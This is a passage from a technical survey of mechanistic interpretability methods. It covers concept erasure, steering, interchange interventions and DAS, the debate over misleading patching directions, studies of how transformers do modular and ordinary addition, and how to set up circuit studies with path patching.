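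The random control is important when the erasure is large. To erase the grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the damage was unrelated to grammar. In a second control, they gave the true label back to the network as an extra input and retrained the layer that predicts words. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that erasing the relations had removed other information as well.

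*LEACE* (2023) introduced a more economical method. It erases a concept in a single step, with the smallest possible average change to the activations. In the notation of *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), with $h$ for the activation, the formula is

$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(h - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance. Reading from the right, the formula centres and whitens the activation. $P$ then picks out the part that correlates with the concept, $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original. For a yes-or-no concept, $P$ covers at most one direction, whereas Elazar and colleagues deleted 36 to erase phrase starts. If the activations are already centred and whitened, LEACE simply subtracts the component along the concept's direction, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves.

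After LEACE, the two classes have the same average activation, and no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation. This property is called linear guardedness. The classes can still differ in other ways. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that some linear scores may still rank one class above the other better than chance. Nonlinear traces of the concept can also survive, and an MLP block might use them. A later layer might rebuild the concept from tokens that the researcher didn't edit. The network may therefore still be using the concept even if performance doesn't change after an erasure.

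A drop in performance is ambiguous for a different reason, because any large change to an activation can do damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, give a good example of how to control for this. They wanted to know whether models trained on images use visual representations when they reason about text. For each model they computed a direction $v$ from the difference between the average text representation and the average visual one, and removed it with

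$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

where $\alpha = 1$ removes the component along $v$ completely. In Chameleon-7B, doing this at one layer lowered accuracy on a text task about following directions by 27.6 points, while accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions rose by 5.6. General damage would probably have hurt both.

Removing $v$ may change the activations more than removing a random direction does, because they may have a much larger component along $v$. To make the comparison fairer, Zhang and colleagues also removed directions that took away an equal amount of the activation's energy (its squared length). Over the model's first eight layers, removing $v$ hurt the spatial task by 15.2 points more than the logic task, while removing the energy-matched directions hurt the spatial task by 1.9 points less than the logic task.

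In two other models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, image understanding and image generation follow separate pathways. Probes could decode spatial information from the understanding pathway, but removing directions there damaged performance broadly, not just on spatial tasks. The models may still use the information, because it may be too entangled with everything else to remove cleanly.

### Adding the concept's direction

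When researchers erase a concept, they can predict only that performance will fall. A more demanding test is to change the concept's value and predict the new answer. In the Mary and John sentence, if the network uses the concept, pushing the activation along the probe's direction towards "Mary is the subject" should change the answer to "John".

The simplest way to do this is to add a multiple of the direction, $h \leftarrow h + \beta v$, which researchers call steering. It shifts every token by the same amount, including tokens where the concept is irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues' formula with a negative $\alpha$ instead strengthens whatever component each token already has along $v$. Setting $\alpha = 2$ reverses that component, and if $v$ is the difference between the class averages, it also reverses the correlation between the activation and the concept. *MidSteer* uses this reversed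 correlation to define switching one concept for another.

Steering can succeed even if the network doesn't normally use the direction. If $\beta$ is large enough, the activation takes values that no real input produces, and later layers may respond in ways they otherwise never would. The researcher can choose $\beta$ to match the normal difference between the classes, but the rest of the activation still comes from the original input, and the combination may be unnatural. Taking the new value from a real run of the network is less artificial.

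### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention is activation patching used to test a prediction. The researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might follow, changes one variable in the algorithm, makes what should be the matching change in the network, and compares the two outputs.

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark MIB, which compares methods for doing this, includes the addition of two-digit numbers. The hypothesised algorithm, the one taught in school, adds the ones digits, sets a "carry" variable to 1 if there is a ten to carry and to 0 otherwise, and then adds the carry to the tens digits. One test uses the base input 17 + 25 and the counterfactual input 30 + 47.

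1. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. In 30 + 47, the ones digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0.
3. In the algorithm, replace the carry for 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47. The tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and the answer becomes 32.
4. In the network, process 17 + 25, but replace the part of the activation that supposedly encodes the carry with its value from the run on 30 + 47.

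If the network answers 32, the two outputs match. If it still answers 42, the swapped part evidently didn't control the carry. If it answers 77, the swap copied the whole counterfactual sum. An answer of 32 is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because very little besides a carry variable would produce it.

The share of such tests on which the outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

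$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow c}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi\leftarrow c}(b)\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is a set of pairs, each with a base input $b$ and a counterfactual input $c$. $\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow c}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on $b$ when the variable $X$ takes its value from $c$. $\mathcal{N}_{\Pi\leftarrow c}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ when the chosen part of the activation, $\Pi$, takes its value from $c$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. An IIA of 100% means the algorithm correctly predicts the network's response to every swap in the set. The score doesn't cover untested swaps, and Méloux and colleagues note that researchers usually have to sample the pairs because there are too many to test.

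The remaining problem is to find which part of the activation to swap. Swapping the whole activation would replace every other variable encoded there as well. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a few perpendicular directions and swaps only the components along them. With a single direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_b' = h_b + (v\cdot h_c - v\cdot h_b)\,v$$

where $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the activations from the two inputs. DAS starts with random directions, makes the swap, compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent to bring the two closer together. A probe learns a direction from which one can predict the concept, whereas DAS learns a direction along which a swap changes the output as the concept says it should. Like a probe, DAS can overfit, so it needs many training pairs and a separate test set.

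The method assumes that different variables occupy separate parts of the activation, but Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not hold in real networks. IIA also misses effects that are too small to change the model's answer. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) used DAS to look for the variable "the subject's name came first" in GPT-2 small. IIA was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, but 0% for each of that layer's heads alone and less than 20% for the two most important heads together. Those two heads do contribute, but neither is strong enough to change the answer without the other heads.

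### Scores for the carry, the answer's position and the answer itself

MIB also includes multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered options. The hypothesised algorithm finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter at that position. To separate these two variables, Mueller and colleagues use counterfactual questions that change both the position of the right answer and the letters. Suppose the base question has options A to D and its answer is D, while the counterfactual question has options K to N and its answer is L, the second option. Swapping the position variable should make the network answer B, the base question's second letter, while swapping the answer variable should make it answer L.

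The table gives the average IIA across layers, in percent, with the best layer in brackets. Every method except DAS and the whole-activation swap learns a mask that selects which dimensions or features to exchange.

| What is swapped | Carry, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B | Answer's position, Llama-3.1 8B | Answer letter, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) |
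| Selected raw dimensions | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 66 (73) | 86 (100) |
| Selected principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) | 53 (74) | 65 (99) |
| Selected SAE features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | 58 (65) | 80 (99) |
| Whole activation | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 46 (68) | 77 (100) |

The perfect scores for the answer letter are less informative than they seem, because late in the network the activation at the last token mostly encodes the answer the network is about to give. Swapping the whole activation is therefore enough to transfer that answer. For position, the more interesting variable, swapping the whole activation reached only 68% at the best layer, whereas DAS reached 91%, so DAS must have separated the position from the letter. This is good evidence that Llama-3.1 uses the position of the right option to choose its letter.

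All the methods score poorly on the carry. Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma-2 results to be at chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. Even a swap that does nothing counts as correct whenever the two sums have the same carry. The networks may have no carry variable, or they may encode it in a form that these methods can't isolate. The difference between the two models may arise because Llama-3.1 treats a two-digit number as one token, whereas Gemma-2 splits it into digits.

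SAE features had a lower average score than raw dimensions for every model and variable that Mueller and colleagues tested with both. SAE probes also did poorly in Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison, but this test is more direct because the features had to control the network's output. DAS has an advantage over SAEs because it learns its directions from the algorithm's predictions. Raw dimensions didn't have that advantage, since they went through the same mask-learning procedure as the SAE features.

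Later entries improved on DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two methods from one team that add a nonlinear function to the learned mapping. One also adds a small MLP during training. The largest gains were on questions about cities, where the aim is to change, say, the country that the network associates with Paris without changing the continent or the language. On Llama-3.1, the average score rose from 58 to 70 for country, from 75 to 84 for continent, and from 63 to 72 for language. On multiple-choice questions, the version with the MLP raised the score for position from 77 to 81. The version without the MLP scored 53 on the carry, compared with 54 for DAS, and the team did not submit the version with the MLP for that task.

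Drawing on earlier theoretical work, Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible mapping may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. Powerful probes have the same problem. The simpler method did almost as well as the one with the MLP, which is mildly reassuring, but neither result settles whether the gains reflect variables that the networks use. The simpler nonlinear mapping failed on the carry, which at least shows that it can't produce a high score for every variable.

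### Can a patch wake a dormant pathway?

DAS searches for directions that change the output, so it may find one that does so through a pathway the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, argues that this happens in practice. Swapping activations along a direction changes the output only if the two inputs' activations differ along that direction and movement along it affects the output. According to the paper, a single direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources.

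A network with three hidden units shows how. The network copies its input $x$ to the output:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second unit would affect the output, but it is dormant, because it is always 0. The third unit does all the work. Now take the base input 1 and the counterfactual input 5, and swap along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$:

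$$h_b = (1,0,1), \quad h_c = (5,0,5) \quad\Rightarrow\quad h_b' = (3,2,1), \quad y = 2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$$

The output is 5, as it would be if $v$ encoded the input, even though the swap did not change the third unit. The difference in the disconnected unit moved the dormant unit away from 0, which changed the output.

An MLP block in a transformer can easily contain such directions. In GPT-2 small, it expands each activation to 3,072 numbers and then compresses the result to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the expanded activation have no effect on what the block adds to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search the layer 8 MLP for a direction that encodes the position of the subject's name. Wang and colleagues had not found this MLP to be important for the task. Swapping activations along the direction DAS found reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong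 names by 46.7%. When Makelov and colleagues removed the causally disconnected part of the direction, the reduction was only 13.5%. Swapping the MLP's whole activation increased the logit difference by 8%.

In the residual stream, by contrast, the DAS direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, so the network on average came to prefer the wrong name. The reduction was 127.5% without the part of the direction that the heads that copy the name can't read, and 123.6% when the researchers swapped the whole stream. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and could still find a direction in it that strongly changed the output. I think this last result is the most informative, because a block with random weights can't have learned to represent the subject's position.

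Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" because they think a direction like this reflects how the network actually represents things. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful representation will usually have a disconnected part. Their example is the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction is $(0,0,1)$, and the part that affects the output is $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$. Swapping only that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to classify the third unit as an illusion.

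That calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, which removes the failure, contrary to Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would make it worse. The swap then gives $(1,\,1.6,\,1.8)$, and the output is $2\cdot 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$. But the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because this network has only one output and so only one direction that can affect it. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call the example's division into disconnected, dormant and faithful directions artificial, since rotating the hidden units can make the misleading direction the faithful one.

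Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the network's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can also exaggerate an effect. If the network gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so three with an effect of this size would be enough to change it. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction need only produce the other fact's answer, and would probably not work for any other pair.

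The two groups agree on most of the facts about GPT-2 small. Both found an IIA of about 4% in the MLP and 70% or more in the residual stream. Anyone using DAS can run the checks that separated the two cases, whatever they call the result. If swapping along one direction changes the output but swapping the whole activation does not, the effect depends on a mixture of old and new values that may never occur in a normal run. One possible explanation is that the block contains two copies of the information that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would contain such a pair, and their result with random weights supports this view.

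### How the variable got its value

Even a perfect interchange score covers only what happens after the network has computed the variable. MIB's algorithm for multiple-choice questions gets the position of the right option from a lookup table that lists it for every question. The table doesn't specify how to work out that the box is brown or how to find "brown" among the options. DAS can therefore score 91% on the position variable without showing whether the network compares each option with the question, eliminates the wrong ones, or does something else.

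Mueller and colleagues use the same algorithm for grade-school science questions, where DAS averages 74% on position in Llama-3.1. Answering those questions takes some knowledge of science, and the algorithm replaces all of that knowledge with a lookup table.

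## Addition done by different procedures

Knowing every concept that a network encodes may not be enough to determine its procedure. The best-studied example is addition modulo a number, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Researchers have trained small transformers on this task and described two procedures for it. Probes for the two inputs and the sum would succeed on a network that uses either procedure.

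### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They used 30% of the possible pairs for training, and the network eventually got nearly all of the others right. According to their analysis, it works in three steps:

1. It places each number on a circle, turning $a$ into the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. The angle $w$ between neighbouring numbers is a fixed multiple of $2\pi/113$.
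2. The attention heads and the MLP block multiply the coordinates of the two points, which has the effect of adding their angles:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb$$

3. The last step gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

On a clock face, where $w$ is 30°, the number 10 is at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1). The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The answer 1 therefore scores 1, and its neighbours 0 and 2 each score 0.87.

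With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score 0.998, too close for a reliable choice. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network avoids this problem by doing the same addition on several circles, each with a different $w$, and adding up the scores. Nanda and colleagues' network used values of $w$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times $2\pi/113$. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

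The evidence for this procedure comes largely from the weights. The matrix that converts the MLP's activations into logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that the MLP's activations along one of these directions were close to $44.6\cos wa\cos wb - 43.6\sin wa\sin wb$. The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal in size, and they nearly are. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

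### Adding by averaging

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They call the rotation method the Clock. In one network, they fixed the attention weights at a constant, so that attention could add the two embeddings but not multiply them. This network also learned the task, and it also placed the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that it used another method, which they call the Pizza. It starts from the average of the two points:

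$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$. Their average lies inside the circle, at half the angle of the sum or directly opposite. All pairs with the same answer therefore fall on one line through the centre, and the network has to work out which line it is. (The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.)

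To do so, the network must double the angle and treat opposite points alike. It can manage both with absolute values, which an MLP block computes easily, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$. The resulting score for each candidate is approximately

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

For 10 + 3 on the clock face, the average of the two points is (0.25, 0.067), at an angle of 15°. To double the angle, take

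$$|0.25| - |0.067| = 0.183, \qquad \frac{|0.25+0.067| - |0.25-0.067|}{\sqrt2} = 0.095$$

The point (0.183, 0.095) is at about 27°, so the nearest hour is again 1. The answer 1 scores 0.21, compared with 0.18 for 0 and 0.17 for 2.

The method gives some sums weaker scores than others. The sums 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 have the same answer, but 0 + 1 has a score of 0.77 because 0 and 1 are close together on the circle and their average is far from the centre. The rotation method gives both sums a score of 1. When the inputs are exactly opposite, as in 4 + 10 and 5 + 11, the average is the centre and contains no information about the answer. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak scores. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

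### Why probes would not separate them

Suppose a researcher has both trained networks and wants to probe them for $a$, $b$ and the sum.

1. For $a$, the researcher can read the embedding at the first input. Scoring each candidate $a'$ by $E_a\cdot E_{a'} = \cos w(a-a')$ is a linear operation, and the highest score goes to $a' = a$. This works on any network that places the numbers at different points on a circle.
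2. The same probe works for $b$ at the second input.
3. For the sum, the researcher can read the last activations before the logits. Both networks convert these into logits by a linear step, and the largest logit is the answer. A linear probe with the same weights as that step would be exactly as accurate as the network.

The third point applies to any network that ends in a linear step. If such a network solves a task, the answer is linearly decodable at its last layer, whatever procedure produced it.

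Probing for the sum in the middle of the network is more promising. Just after attention, the averaging method has only the midpoint, and a linear probe can't group midpoints that lie on opposite sides of the centre. A network that had already multiplied the coordinates would pass that test. But neither result would show how the network had combined the inputs. One could also probe for the factor $|\cos w(a-b)/2|$, though only someone who already had the averaging method in mind would think to look for it.

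### Measurements that did

Zhong and colleagues distinguished the two methods by how they respond to changes in the inputs. Averaging treats both inputs alike, so moving either embedding in the same direction has the same effect on a logit. Under multiplication, the effect of moving $a$ depends on $b$. "Gradient symmetricity" measures how similar the gradients for the two inputs are, with 100% meaning that they always point in the same direction.

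Under the averaging formula, the right answer's logit depends on how far apart the inputs are. "Distance irrelevance" measures this dependence and is low if the distance explains most of the variation in that logit. Zhong and colleagues also restricted each network to its three main circles and tested its accuracy.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
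| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

In a comparison using one circle at a time, the averaging formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the rotation formula explained about 75%. Someone who had tested only the rotation formula might have taken 75% as rough confirmation that the network used it.

Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp switch from one method to the other. Neither method covers all of their one-layer networks, since only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. The researchers left the rest for future study.

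Two later papers from an overlapping group of researchers dispute that these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of one strategy, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates and only the right answer belongs to every group. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

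In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded Zhong and colleagues' two networks, grouped the MLP's neurons by frequency and examined their inputs. In both networks, the inputs to the group they examined formed the filled disc that averaging produces, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They also trained 703 networks of each type and found that neither gradient symmetricity nor distance irrelevance always separated ordinary from constant attention.

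The evidence against a clean division is strong, but gradient symmetricity still differed substantially between the two types of network on average. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention contain a term that depends directly on $a+b$, which averaging alone can't produce, and they describe attention there as a weak source of nonlinearity. It therefore seems likely that these networks mostly average the inputs, with a little multiplication. Both sides base their arguments on how neurons and logits vary with $a$ and $b$ together, and they agree that the networks encode the inputs and compute the sum.

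### Three accounts of addition in language models

Language models learn ordinary addition from text, and nobody designs them for it. Researchers have given three accounts of how they do it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated its MLP neurons with more interpretable features and traced how these influenced one another. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to one for "the sum is near 92". The other works out the last digit exactly, using a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

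When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method, including carrying the 1, but the features they traced didn't include a carry. The researchers explain that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

The table-entry feature is also active outside explicit sums. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, it helps the model predict the year 1995, because the year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the last-digit path. The full account is less certain, because the features only approximate the model and the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter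 of the prompts they tried.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on all four arithmetic operations. In Llama3-8B, a linear probe could read the answer at the last token from layer 16 onwards, so they examined individual MLP neurons in those layers. About 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour. Many responded to simple patterns, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of answers that fitted. In the paper's account, the right answer gets the highest logit because many such rules, together called a "bag of heuristics", each add a little to it.

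To test this, they sorted neurons by rule and switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on sums where the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell by less. But the researchers chose the types of rule themselves, and counted a neuron as following a rule if the sums it responded to most strongly overlapped enough with the sums the rule covers. They acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the network.

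Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For example, numbers with the same last digit share a position on the circle of period 10. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. In GPT-J, they replaced the activation at the first number with a fitted helix, which has nine adjustable components. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for its nine largest principal components.

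They propose that GPT-J then uses the Clock method. Attention heads copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, the MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for $a+b$, and later layers convert it into an answer. They acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so the model's use of the trigonometric identity is a hypothesis. This gap matters because, in the modular networks, rotation and averaging start with the same circles and produce the same answer, so the circles and the answer alone can't identify the procedure.

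### Do the accounts conflict?

Differences between models can't explain all the disagreement, because the last two studies both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The accounts describe many of the same facts at different levels. One account describes a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 as following a rule, while another describes it as following a wave of period 10. In Claude, that neuron would belong to the last-digit path. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 resembles Claude's path for rough size.

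The main disagreement is about how the computation is organised. Nikankin and colleagues describe a collection of largely independent rules and regard periodic features as only part of the explanation, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one coordinated operation on the helix. Neurons that individually respond to simple patterns may still be coordinated, and a helix that fits the activations isn't enough to show that they are. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

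Later work supports parts of each account. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating around the circle in which it represents the months. When they patched the relevant part of the activation from this question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 (or, oddly, 114), and never a month.

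The addition happens mainly in the layer 18 MLP, where 28 neurons fall into clusters, each computing the sum for a different period. The periods include 2, 5 and 10 but not 12. This supports the periodic features in the trigonometric account, while the small set of specialised neurons resembles what the heuristics account describes. A correct finding about what a network encodes can also suggest the wrong procedure, since the model represents the months on a circle but doesn't use that circle to add.

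How models handle carrying is less clear. A model that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit doesn't need a carry, which might help explain why methods for finding a carry variable scored poorly on Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. But *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that activations during the addition of several numbers cluster by output digit and, within each cluster, by the incoming carry. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), which is about ordinary arithmetic despite its title, argues that models work digit by digit. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that *Modular Arithmetic* found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that treat a three-digit number as one token.

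Models' errors don't show which procedure they use either. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models from 2025 on long additions. Shifting one of the numbers out of line and carrying wrongly when a column added up to 9 or 10 together accounted for 87.9% of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either an imprecise estimate of size or a noisy carry variable could produce the carrying mistakes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) argues that the difficulty with carries casts doubt on the addition circuits found so far, which may be only an incidental part of how the models add.

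## Setting up a circuit study and tracing a circuit by hand

Researchers disagree about how language models add, partly because finding a representation, such as a helix, doesn't show which components use it or in what order. A circuit study looks for those components and the connections between them. The best-known example is Wang and colleagues' study of the Mary and John sentence, which they did by hand and others have retested many times. Such a study begins with several choices that can affect which circuit it finds.

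### The behaviour and the counterfactual

A behaviour is easiest to trace when the network performs it reliably and the answer is a single token, because the researcher can then compare two logits at one position. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, using both orders of the names and choosing names, places and objects from short lists. Every word on the lists was one token long, so positions stayed aligned between sentences from the same template.

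A circuit found this way explains the behaviour only on sentences of this kind, and the fillers may matter more than the researcher expects. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's version of the task, GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of the sentences whose object was "the keys" and on 7.5% of the others. (They counted any next word except the right name as a failure, so the model didn't necessarily choose the wrong name.)

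The counterfactual largely defines the task. Changing only which name repeats tests how the network chooses between Mary and John. Replacing every name, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", tests more broadly which components carry any information about the names or the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring, since they narrow down what information each component carries. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to explain. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names for both purposes.

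Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the important words instead of writing a second sentence. Zhang and Nanda tried this on the second "John" and found that one early attention head appeared to hurt the model's performance, although other evidence shows that it helps. The head normally attends from the second "John" to the first, and the noise largely destroyed that pattern. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words with similar words, which keeps the input close to what the network normally handles.

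### What to replace, and how to measure the effect

When researchers remove a component's output, they have to replace it with something. Zero is the simplest value, but it is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they used zero. Replacing the output with its average over a dataset keeps whatever is constant across the dataset and removes whatever varies. The original sentences all repeat a name, so an average over them would preserve that information. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over the three-name sentences instead, taking a separate average for each template to preserve the grammar.

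The third option is the activation from a single counterfactual sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer this because it lets the researcher control exactly what changes and tends to keep the network closer to its normal operation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three options on one scale. Suppose that some number in the network is $a$ on the original sentence and $a'$ on the counterfactual. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two and $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing $a$ with a value $v$ is then equivalent to a dose of

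$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the number unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two sentences, and −1 swaps in the counterfactual value. If the number is 6 on the original sentence and 4 on the counterfactual, setting it to zero gives a dose of −5, far past the swap. Using the average works better, but not for every sentence. For one of the two main heads that Ahmad and colleagues studied in this task, the typical dose was close to 0, but the dose fell outside −1 to 1 for 40% of sentence pairs, compared with 8% for the other head.

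Researchers also choose between removing information and restoring it. Removing works better for finding components that the network needs together, but it can miss components when any one of them is enough. Restoring can hide the early parts of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its value already reflects the head's effect. Removing components one at a time finds both the head and the neuron.

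Most studies of this task use the logit difference as their metric. Because the logits are a nearly linear function of the residual stream, the components' contributions to them roughly add up. Anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out. Probabilities are less convenient because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy changes only when the top answer does. KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution has moved, also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

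The logit difference can also mislead in a restoring experiment, where the wrong name starts out ahead. A patch that merely damages the network can bring the two logits closer together, which looks like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the two logits separately.

Finally, the researcher must decide what counts as a node. The usual advice is to start with whole layers of the residual stream, move on to heads and MLP blocks, and only then test individual connections. Wang and colleagues treated a head at a particular token position as a node, so their circuit specifies where each head acts. Smaller units can reveal differences that an analysis of heads misses. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) repeated the study with sparse autoencoder features and largely agreed with the circuit of heads, but found subtle differences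 between sentences beginning "When Mary and John" and those beginning "When John and Mary".

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching measures a head's total effect, including its effect through later components, so it can't distinguish a head that writes the answer from one that influences the head that writes it. It can also miss important heads. When Zhang and Nanda patched heads one at a time on this task, they detected at most one of the three heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as writing the answer.

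Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one component on another. To test how a "sender" head affects the query vectors of some "receiver" heads, for example, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the network on the original sentence and on the three-name sentence, and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output from the three-name sentence, while holding every other head at its original output. Let the MLP blocks recompute. Save the queries that the receivers would now produce.
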